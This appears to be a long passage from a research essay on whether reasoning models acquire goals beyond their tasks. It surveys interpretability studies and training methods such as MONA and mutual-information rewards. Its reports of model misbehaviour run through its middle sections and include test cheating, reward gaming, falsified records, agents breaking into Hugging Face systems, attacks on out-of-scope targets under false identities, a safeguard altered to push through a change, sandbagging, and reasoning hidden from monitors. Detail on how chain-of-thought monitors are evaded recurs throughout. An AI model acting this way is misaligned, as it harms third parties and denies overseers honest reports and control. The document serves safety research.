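The researchers also found that the model planned ahead when it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second. It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The stored ending affected the choice of the words before it, which is within-task planning over about ten tokens, with no written plan. The model hadn't had the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that o3 had, so this ability may have come largely from learning to predict human verse.

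In other cases, the model's text didn't match the computation in its activations. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one route, computed the last digit along another, and combined the two. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. In another case, a user asked for a calculation that involved the cosine of a large number and suggested that the result was 4. The model can't compute such a cosine in its activations. It wrote down a value that would make the result 4, and the researchers traced that value back to the user's suggestion. Choosing a step in the written calculation for where it led could be a small piece of planning, or just a habit of making the working fit a suggested answer.

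These methods have large gaps. The researchers estimated that their tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model did. Looped networks may be even harder to read. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Huginn's hidden states while it did arithmetic and found only limited evidence of readable steps. What they could decode depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. More repetitions also helped much less than letting a model write out its reasoning, so at Huginn's scale the hidden reasoning was not a good substitute for text.

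A simpler approach is to train a probe for one property, such as dishonesty. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in the test scenarios. They still considered it too weak to rely on as a defense, in part because it may respond to things that accompany deception, such as the topic, rather than to deception itself. Such a probe can flag a response as dishonest, but it doesn't show the purpose of the dishonesty.

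*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a test of whether a model's goals can be read. Four teams had to find out what was wrong with a model that secretly exploits the biases of its scoring system, the original of the one Sheshadri and colleagues replicated. Three teams succeeded, using features in the model's activations along with its training data and behavior. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The organizers knew the answer because they had heavily trained the model to have this objective. An objective that arose by itself might be fainter, or might be active only in situations the auditors didn't think to try.

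Finding a feature that represents reward or being shut down wouldn't show that a model has a goal. Language models represent many things that aren't their goals, because they have to understand text about them. To show that a model has a goal that extends beyond the task, researchers would need to find a representation of something that happens after the task, change it, and find that the model's current choices change as a result.

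## Observations of frontier models in training and use

Researchers mostly study frontier models by watching what the models do and reading what they write, without changing anything inside them. These observations have an advantage over laboratory experiments because the models have gone through the full training that companies use for their products. The models also work on tasks that last hours or days, and some of their tools connect to real systems.

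The disadvantage is that no comparison isolates the cause of a difference in behavior. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, behaves differently from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI changed many things between the two, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. More reward for useful thinking could explain a difference, but so could any of the other changes. Observation can help show whether a model is acting from habit, planning within its task or pursuing something beyond it, but it is weak evidence about which part of training is responsible.

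### Cheating that upsets the measurement

METR tries to measure how long a task a model can handle. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, it gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) couldn't get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such runs:

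| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

To see why the rule matters so much, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a time horizon below 16 hours, while counting it as success gives 70% and a horizon above 16 hours. Discarding the four runs with cheating leaves three successes out of six, which puts the horizon at exactly 16 hours but on less evidence. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures for Sol robust.

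The submissions that extracted information about the hidden tests look like planning within the task, because they helped only if Sol used the information later. But if training rewarded similar probing, Sol could have learned it as a habit. Neither explanation requires a goal beyond the task. OpenAI also told METR about attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealment could serve a goal that outlasts the task, but it could equally protect the result of a single task.

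METR judged that Sol wasn't capable enough to automate AI research fully. It also found it reassuring that the misbehavior was so open, since a company that detects and reports cheating would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought. However, it said that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

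### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

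About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of Sol. OpenAI had given them exercises from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

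By then, the agents knew how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They hoped to find information on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

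This mistake is good evidence of planning. An agent that habitually submitted any matching flag would have succeeded at once. These agents instead spent days on an obstacle that didn't exist, because they had a false belief about the scorer. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, o3's choices followed beliefs that researchers had planted about its grader. The ExploitGym agents formed their belief themselves, from something they had read, and acted on it in a much more elaborate way.

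Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They also used Sol for the analysis, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack.

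Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined hoping that something useful would turn up. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the message board took part. So the agents that directed the work seem to have been planning, while some of the others may only have been copying the agents around them. The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

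The agents put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their actions, but nearly always to fool the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to hide from people. The agents also did not appear to try to disguise their chains of thought, although a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen those too. If the agents had shared a lasting aim of escaping human control, we would expect them to try harder to hide from people, though the investigators' searches could have missed subtle attempts.

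### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents risked failing their own exercise to help other agents. For example, several left behind a program that would report on the scorer after their run had ended. One reasoned that it would never see the result and that leaving the program would be altruistic. This behavior resembles the imagined experiment with the hint file, in which a model gives up part of its score to help whichever model comes next. Taken at face value, helping other agents is a beyond-task goal.

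The sacrifices may not show that the agents shared a goal. Many of the volunteers thought that the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose. One that still had a large budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents sent messages pressuring some volunteers to keep a promise, and those volunteers may have treated the messages as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that training had also taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that training rewarded a group for its joint result, agents would have earned reward by helping each other, and a habit of cooperating would explain the sacrifices about as well as a shared goal does.

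Not every agent made the sacrifice. The one that first proposed the reporting programs had prepared a more ambitious version for its own run. It estimated that the program would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of ruining the agent's result, so it removed the program minutes before submitting. This is within-task planning, because the agent wrote out numerical estimates and then acted on them.

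In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful for that. This explanation fits most of what the agents wrote about the scorer, but it is less convincing for the agents that knowingly gave up a chance of completing their own task.

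Telling some agents that all the others had finished would help separate the explanations. An agent that wanted to help the others would stop leaving reports, while one that shared information out of habit might continue. The investigators couldn't run this test because they had no access to the research model. Their investigation also didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to investigate this, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behavior.

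### A better-behaved successor

OpenAI designed some of its tests of Astra in response to the incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes these comparisons:

| Behavior tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to work around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
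| Attacked a planted target outside a very hard exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra was trained. During training, OpenAI had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions on other tasks, but it hadn't built environments to imitate the test with the planted target. So Astra's restraint carried over to situations it hadn't been trained on. This restraint could be a habit of stopping at barriers, or Astra could be predicting that crossing them would reduce its reward.

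Astra may also have recognized some of the tests. In one of Apollo Research's scenarios, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

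OpenAI's most realistic comparison used 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, the user wanted an emergency change released, and Astra altered a safeguard that blocked it. OpenAI attributes most such behavior to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. All four cases it describes served the user's request, so they are consistent with habit or planning within the task. Neither model was flagged at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

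In this comparison, Astra wrote about being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A bigger problem is that OpenAI identified misbehavior by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's tends to reveal less. Astra could therefore have fewer flags partly because the monitor could see less. This problem affects the tests in the table less, because they mostly depend on what the model did.

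### When the instructions spell out the scope

The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra behaved much worse in simulations of difficult security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other models imitated every system that Astra contacted, so its actions had no real effects. In some runs, Astra attacked an unrelated open-source software project. It invented false identities, and it made useful contributions to gain the developers' trust before offering them malicious code.

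Astra showed this behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

The drop from 12% to 0.4% is hard to explain if Astra has a fixed goal of getting the flag by any means, since one more sentence in the instructions wouldn't change such a goal. It fits better with Astra treating actions as allowed when its instructions don't mention them. But in a subset of runs where violations were more likely, Astra considered the scope of the exercise every time and often went on to violate it, so it didn't simply misread its instructions. It often asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even in some cases where it had recognized that they were automated. Astra seems to recognize that it may not have permission, and to decide in favor of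 finishing the task.

A within-task planner that aims only for a high score could also produce the drop in violations. An explicit ban makes it more likely that breaking the rule will count as failure, so such a planner would comply. To distinguish obedience from score-seeking, the Institute could keep the ban but convince the model that the scorer checks only the flag. If violations became common again, score-seeking would be the better explanation.

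The Hugging Face agents are a reason not to rely on clear wording alone. They were clearly told to use only the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail, and they responded by trying to fool the scorer. The cases aren't directly comparable, because those agents were mostly copies of a different model, many had impossible tasks, and they could see others breaking the rule.

Astra also often considered that the Institute's environment might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had good reason to think the targets were fake. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. An earlier evaluation by the Institute did give agents live internet access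 so they could download tools. Its prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't. OpenAI describes 19 events from that evaluation, two involving Sol, and explains that the Institute had meant to authorize attacks only on the simulated networks.

### Reasoning that Astra can adjust

Astra is also much better than earlier models at following instructions about its chain of thought. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compliance rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, so most of the increase came in the last step. Astra could alternate capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation. When OpenAI told it not to think about a history question, it filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. That question mainly required recall, so Astra may not have needed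 any hidden reasoning to answer it.

Astra was less monitorable than Sol in ordinary tests, mostly because it wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When the two models' chains were compared at the same, longer lengths, the gap closed on several tests but remained on two. In those two, a change the researchers had made affected Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the change.

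OpenAI also tested whether Astra behaves differently when told that a monitor is reading its reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed it to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message saying that this monitor could see the model's free text but not its tool calls. Although OpenAI hadn't asked Astra to hide anything, it wrote much less, and some successful attacks involved no written reasoning at all. The monitor caught substantially fewer of the successful attacks, while a monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

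In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. Here, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made little difference to how many of its deliberate errors the monitor caught. When OpenAI told Astra to evade detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of them. With the same instructions, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors.

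The results fit within-task planning better than a standing aim of hiding reasoning from overseers, which we would expect to make Astra hide its reasoning in both experiments. In the first experiment, Astra had an attack to carry out and knew what the monitor couldn't see, so writing less was a way to succeed. It may also have taken the message as a hint to keep quiet. Controllability doesn't belong to any of the three grades, because it is an ability that could serve a habit, a plan or a lasting goal.

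Astra has a limited ability to hide its reasoning. OpenAI asked it to solve mathematics problems secretly while doing a coding task, choosing problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could see everything always detected this. This agrees with METR's earlier finding that models show their reasoning when a hint requires a long calculation. However, the amount of reasoning Astra can do without writing it down seems to have grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. Greenblatt had measured a doubling every nine months, and at that rate the increase would have taken more than two years. The Institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

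OpenAI doesn't know why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought through grading, and quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause the rise. Unlike in earlier models, controllability increased especially during reinforcement learning. This is a warning that such training can make reasoning text easier for a model to control even when nobody grades the text. But the evidence comes from a single model, and OpenAI hasn't published experiments that remove one part of the training at a time.

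### How the developer judged the risk

OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough to release mainly because it respects restrictions better than Sol. OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It concedes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It also says it won't accept a further loss of monitorability beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations.

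This judgment depends on the behavioral tests, which are harder to trust when a model often suspects it is being tested and can control what it writes. Astra misbehaves less visibly than Sol and is better at avoiding detection, so it also fits METR's description of a later model that might be more worrying. The improvement could be real, or Astra could have learned what evaluators look for.

The Institute's scope test is some evidence that Astra does not have a general strategy of looking good. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, but it still attacked targets outside the scope, while discussing the scope in reasoning that the testers could read. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test should have stayed within the scope. But Astra may have decided that attacking simulated targets was harmless, in which case the test is little evidence of how it would treat targets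 it believed were real.

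## Trials of training methods meant to prevent the problem

Developers could try to keep rewarded thinking from leading to unwanted goals in several ways. They could select thoughts for something other than their results, limit how far ahead rewards extend, keep the reasoning readable, or stop a bad habit learned on one task from spreading to others. Companies have publicly reported using two such methods on frontier models. OpenAI tries to leave chains of thought ungraded, and Anthropic has changed the instructions that Claude receives during training. Researchers have tested the other methods on smaller models, except for approval of internal steps, which is still a proposal.

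### Choosing thoughts because an overseer would approve

Christiano proposed in 2014 that the approval of an overseer, Hugh, govern the thoughts of a machine, Arthur, as well as its actions. Arthur would do a calculation because Hugh would rate doing it highly, not because the result should improve Arthur's predictions. As an example, Christiano described a function he had written that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labeled some cases "use method A" and others "use method B", and trained a model to predict his labels. A reasoning model could learn from such labels when to factor and when to use trial and error.

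This would change which thoughts training reinforces. In the earlier example, the thought "How will this be scored?" raised a model's pass rate from 50% to 70%, so outcome reward reinforced it regardless of what it led to. Hugh might approve of the thought when it reminds the model to handle empty inputs, but he wouldn't approve if the model's next step was to look for ways to recognize the three test cases. Christiano argued that if Hugh's judgments are coherent, steps he rates highly add up to behavior he approves of. Christiano also thought that such a system wouldn't search for actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search.

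One objection is that this leads to a regress. Finding out whether Hugh would approve of a step takes computation, which has steps of its own. If each of those needs approval first, Arthur can never begin. Christiano answered that the lowest-level steps don't need approval when they happen, because approval matters only in choosing the program or rule of thumb that produces them. In practice, approval would work largely through habits.

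This deals with the regress, but a reader of the essay raised a harder problem. Approving internal steps may only shift Hugh's mistakes from judging actions to judging steps, and if he wrongly approves a step, Arthur takes it. The reply was that Hugh should understand more than the process that proposes the steps, perhaps because developers improve the overseer and the system together. That limits what the system can do, since Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them. Christiano also acknowledged that data about cause and effect is far more plentiful than data about what a user approves of, and that a system built from approved parts might still make decisions too subtle for Hugh to follow.

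Hugh also has to rate steps in a way that reflects how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Process reward, which scores the written steps of a solution, is the nearest thing to a trial of Christiano's idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trace the method to Uesato and colleagues (2022), who compared it with outcome reward on grade-school mathematics problems. The two methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers. But to get correct reasoning as well, the researchers needed feedback on the steps or a learned scorer that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with the right answer, their best system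 made reasoning errors in 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. They trained one scorer on those judgments and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempts at a problem. The step scorer picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the final-answer scorer did so 72.4% of the time. They used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, so the study doesn't show how training on the scores would change a model's thinking.

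Process reward then became less common in training for mathematics. DeepSeek's researchers listed it among their unsuccessful attempts because steps were hard to define and to check automatically, and the model could easily exploit the scorer. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* describes the recipe for the released DeepSeek-R1, which rewards right answers and consistent use of one language in the chain of thought. The language reward grades only the presentation of the text.

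Step scores are more common in research on models that use tools. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several examples. StepTool rewards a tool call for succeeding and for contributing to the task, and o1-Coder combines step scores with test results. ARBOR, a method for search agents, adds step scores so that the model can still learn when all its attempts have the same outcome. The survey also notes that reward models bring their weaknesses into training. Frontier companies disclose little about how much they use step scores.

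Many step scores depend on a step's results rather than its soundness. One inexpensive automatic method is to sample many continuations from a step and record the fraction that reach the right answer. In the programming example, the score would be 0.7 with the thought "How will this be scored?" and 0.5 without it. Training on these scores favors the thought for its results, as outcome reward does, but with less noise. Process reward changes what training selects for only if steps are scored on whether they are sound.

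Even sound step scores may not prevent the problem, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for a whole episode. An early step therefore gets credit for raising the scores of later ones, and a model can learn to choose early steps for their effect on later scores.

### Limiting how far ahead reward reaches

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action a in state s that maximizes

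r(s, a) + E[all later rewards]

Under MONA, it favors the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on artificial loan applications, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small commercial model from Google. The model first rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality. It then sees only the rewritten text and decides whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow points to the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always does.

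Suppose a neutral summary leads to the correct decision 70% of the time, while one whose tone depends on nationality always does, and the monitor objects to neither and scores them the same. Ordinary training gives the summaries average rewards of 0.7 and 1, so it favors the slanted one. MONA rewards a summary only with the monitor's score, so it doesn't favor slanting the text.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. For one Welsh applicant, it described a low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same finances left very little disposable income. Changing nationalities greatly reduced the model's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as high as it could have without using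 nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

Reward may have amplified an existing habit that happened to carry useful information, so the slanted summaries need not reflect a plan to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

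The forecast has to be independent of real results. In one variation, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the outcome as the forecast, and the model soon learned to slant its summaries for the frozen copy. Human forecasts could fail in the same way. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bid up the summary's value, and the overseer would reward the summary without knowing why.

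MONA gives up some performance by design. In the loan task, it loses the points that came from using nationality, as the designers wanted. In a programming task where the model wrote its own tests before the code, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate high-quality tests. The real loss would be good strategies that an overseer can't recognize beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts. In a talk, *Optimization around Control*, Farquhar called building foresight back in "a slightly delicate dance". Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think monitoring and fixing the rewards is enough for now.

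*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) shows how hard it may be to get the intended behavior from MONA with a learned forecast. In this small grid game, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In data released with the original study, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while an agent trained with MONA and a perfect forecast never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect forecast with a learned one, the best version also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

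An agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the training prevented it. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and attributes its failures mainly to the short training. The learned forecast also includes a prediction of whether the agent will cheat, so training the forecast requires someone who can identify cheating, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when nobody can.

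MONA's main limit for reasoning models is that it only restricts optimization across steps. In the language experiments, each step was a whole turn, so any thoughts written within a turn still shared its reward. A model could still learn to think about the scorer and write code that recognizes the test cases, all within a single turn. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough to evaluate accurately. Training can also still reward the model for misleading the overseer about how useful its current action will be.

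MONA does little directly about goals that a model has acquired elsewhere, such as in pretraining. It gives each step credit only for the reward at that step, instead of for rewards through the end of the episode, and this doesn't rule out a lasting goal. But the model would get less practice at carrying out plans that the overseer doesn't understand, and it might need such plans to pursue a lasting goal.

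### Making the answer depend on the text

Other methods accept that a model may choose thoughts for their results, and try to ensure that people can read those thoughts. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have the model read a question and write a chain of thought, then remove the question so that the model must answer from the chain alone. "Markovian" means that what happens next depends only on the current state, which here is the text of the reasoning.

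The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

reward = log π(answer | chain) − log π₀(answer | chain₀)

If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 after the trained model's chain and 0.2 after the original model's chain, the reward is about 1.39. De Sabbata and colleagues used a similar score, but their model could still see the question when answering, so it didn't have to use its reasoning.

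Viteri and colleagues compared this with training in which the question stayed visible:

| Test | Before training | Question visible | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Adding lists of numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

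The method lowered scores by an average of three to four percentage points, mostly on general knowledge. This is probably because a model can often recall a fact without reasoning, and removing the question forces it to write down something it didn't need. On the addition task, the model at first listed the numbers and guessed a total, but after training it wrote out each partial sum. Corrupting the reasoning text also hurt the models that couldn't see the question more than those that could, so their answers depended on that text. The trials used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

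The method ensures that the text contains enough to reach the answer, but not that it includes the model's reasons. A model that started from a friend's answer could still write plausible algebra leading to it and never mention the friend. Viteri and colleagues accept this limit and aim for informative reasoning instead of a full record of how the model decided.

### Rewarding information about the answer

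Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), leave the question in place and reward mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two things here are the chain of thought and the output. For each question, the training program samples 16 chains and outputs. It then scores each chain by how much better it predicts its own output than the chains do on average:

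score = log π(output | own chain) − log(average of π(output | each chain))

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average across all four chains is 0.35, so the score is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after every chain, the score is zero. Computing the score requires no labels, and the result doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

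Anwar and colleagues first used the mutual-information reward to prevent damage. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems where any negative answer earned full reward, and also rewarded it when a monitor judged its reasoning honest. In one case, the model wrote sensible reasoning about melting snowballs and then answered "−50", and the monitor judged the reasoning honest. With the mutual-information reward added, cheating never became common on these problems. On a programming task, the model gradually stopped cheating. When translating theorems into a formal language, it cheated less but didn't stop.

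They then tried to repair three models that had already become harder to monitor. The training rewarded mutual information and penalized large changes in the outputs, with no reward for doing the task.

The first was a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to shorten its reasoning. That training had cut the median chain of thought from 886 tokens to 256 with no loss of accuracy. But another model's score for how readable and complete the reasoning was had fallen from 0.92 to 0.80. The repair raised the score to 0.90 and the median length to 598 tokens. With a heavier penalty on changing the outputs, the score was 0.86 and the median length was 341 tokens. So the length penalty had removed some reasoning that was useful to a monitor, and restoring it undid some of the shortening.

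The second was a Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while fooling a monitor. Repair brought the monitor's accuracy back to about 79%, its level before reinforcement learning. The model also cheated less than it had before that training.

The third was a version of gpt-oss-120b acting as a customer-support agent. Synthetic documents had taught it to conceal product defects and had warned it about a monitor that reads its reasoning, and it had learned to leave the defects out of its chain of thought. These are the results:

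| Version | Denied the defect | Disclosed the defect | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| After the documents | 75.7% | 11.8% | 72.8% |
| After repair | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The monitor's perfect score in the last row is weak evidence that it can detect deception, because the repaired model never denied a defect and a monitor that always answered "honest" would have scored the same. The experiment shows that the training restored honest behavior, but not that the training would expose a model that kept deceiving people. The second repair has the same problem to a lesser extent. The shortened model gives cleaner evidence, because its reasoning became more complete while its accuracy stayed about the same, but it had no misconduct to reveal.

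Another experiment bears more directly on unspoken considerations. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on prompts containing clues that it was being tested. The share of its chains of thought that mentioned being tested rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with one setting, but fell to 7.2% with a weaker penalty on changing the model's outputs. In every version, the model also complied with far fewer harmful requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the training had brought out existing thoughts or changed what the model noticed.

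The most serious objection is that the score uses the model's own probabilities, so a model could develop a private code for its answers and score as high as it would with plain English. Anwar and colleagues found anecdotal signs of this, and suggest using another model's probabilities instead. In a related check after training, Viteri and colleagues found that reasoning written by Llama also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, which is too weak to decode a sophisticated code. Another drawback is that the repaired models generally wrote longer chains.

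### Leaving the chain of thought ungraded

OpenAI's main approach is to avoid putting any training pressure on the reasoning text. It describes the chain of thought as a private space where the model can think without punishment. It adopted this policy because of the earlier finding that a model penalized for stating an intention to cheat may keep cheating without stating the intention.

The drawback is that developers can't train against misconduct they can see. Baker and colleagues found that basing part of the reward on a monitor's assessment of the model's reasoning could at first make the model both more capable and better behaved. They call giving up such gains a "monitorability tax". Farquhar doubts that companies will keep accepting it, because it would be politically difficult to release a system that their own monitor keeps flagging.

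Leaving the reasoning ungraded also doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways grading only the output can affect the reasoning. First, the same network writes both, so a model that learns to write innocent answers may start writing innocent thoughts. Second, if innocent thoughts make an innocent answer more likely, rewarding the answer reinforces those thoughts too. The researchers tried using separate networks for reasoning and answers, and applying the output penalty only to output tokens. According to their post *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, these remedies improved monitorability in two of three settings without making the models worse at their tasks.

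A penalty unrelated to honesty may have a similar effect. In follow-up experiments, Golechha, Black and Bloom told models about flaws in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws. The models learned to exploit them anyway. The reasoning of a model trained with a penalty for drifting from its original behavior did not match its actions, while the reasoning of a model trained without the penalty stayed faithful. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to what an obedient model would write while the reward changed the actions. The comparison covers only two runs, but it matters for the Markovian method, which relies on the same kind of penalty to prevent secret codes.

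More encouragingly, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor even when the reasoning text itself isn't rewarded, though the benefit shrinks with very hard tasks. Whether an ungraded chain of thought stays informative seems to depend on the rest of the training.

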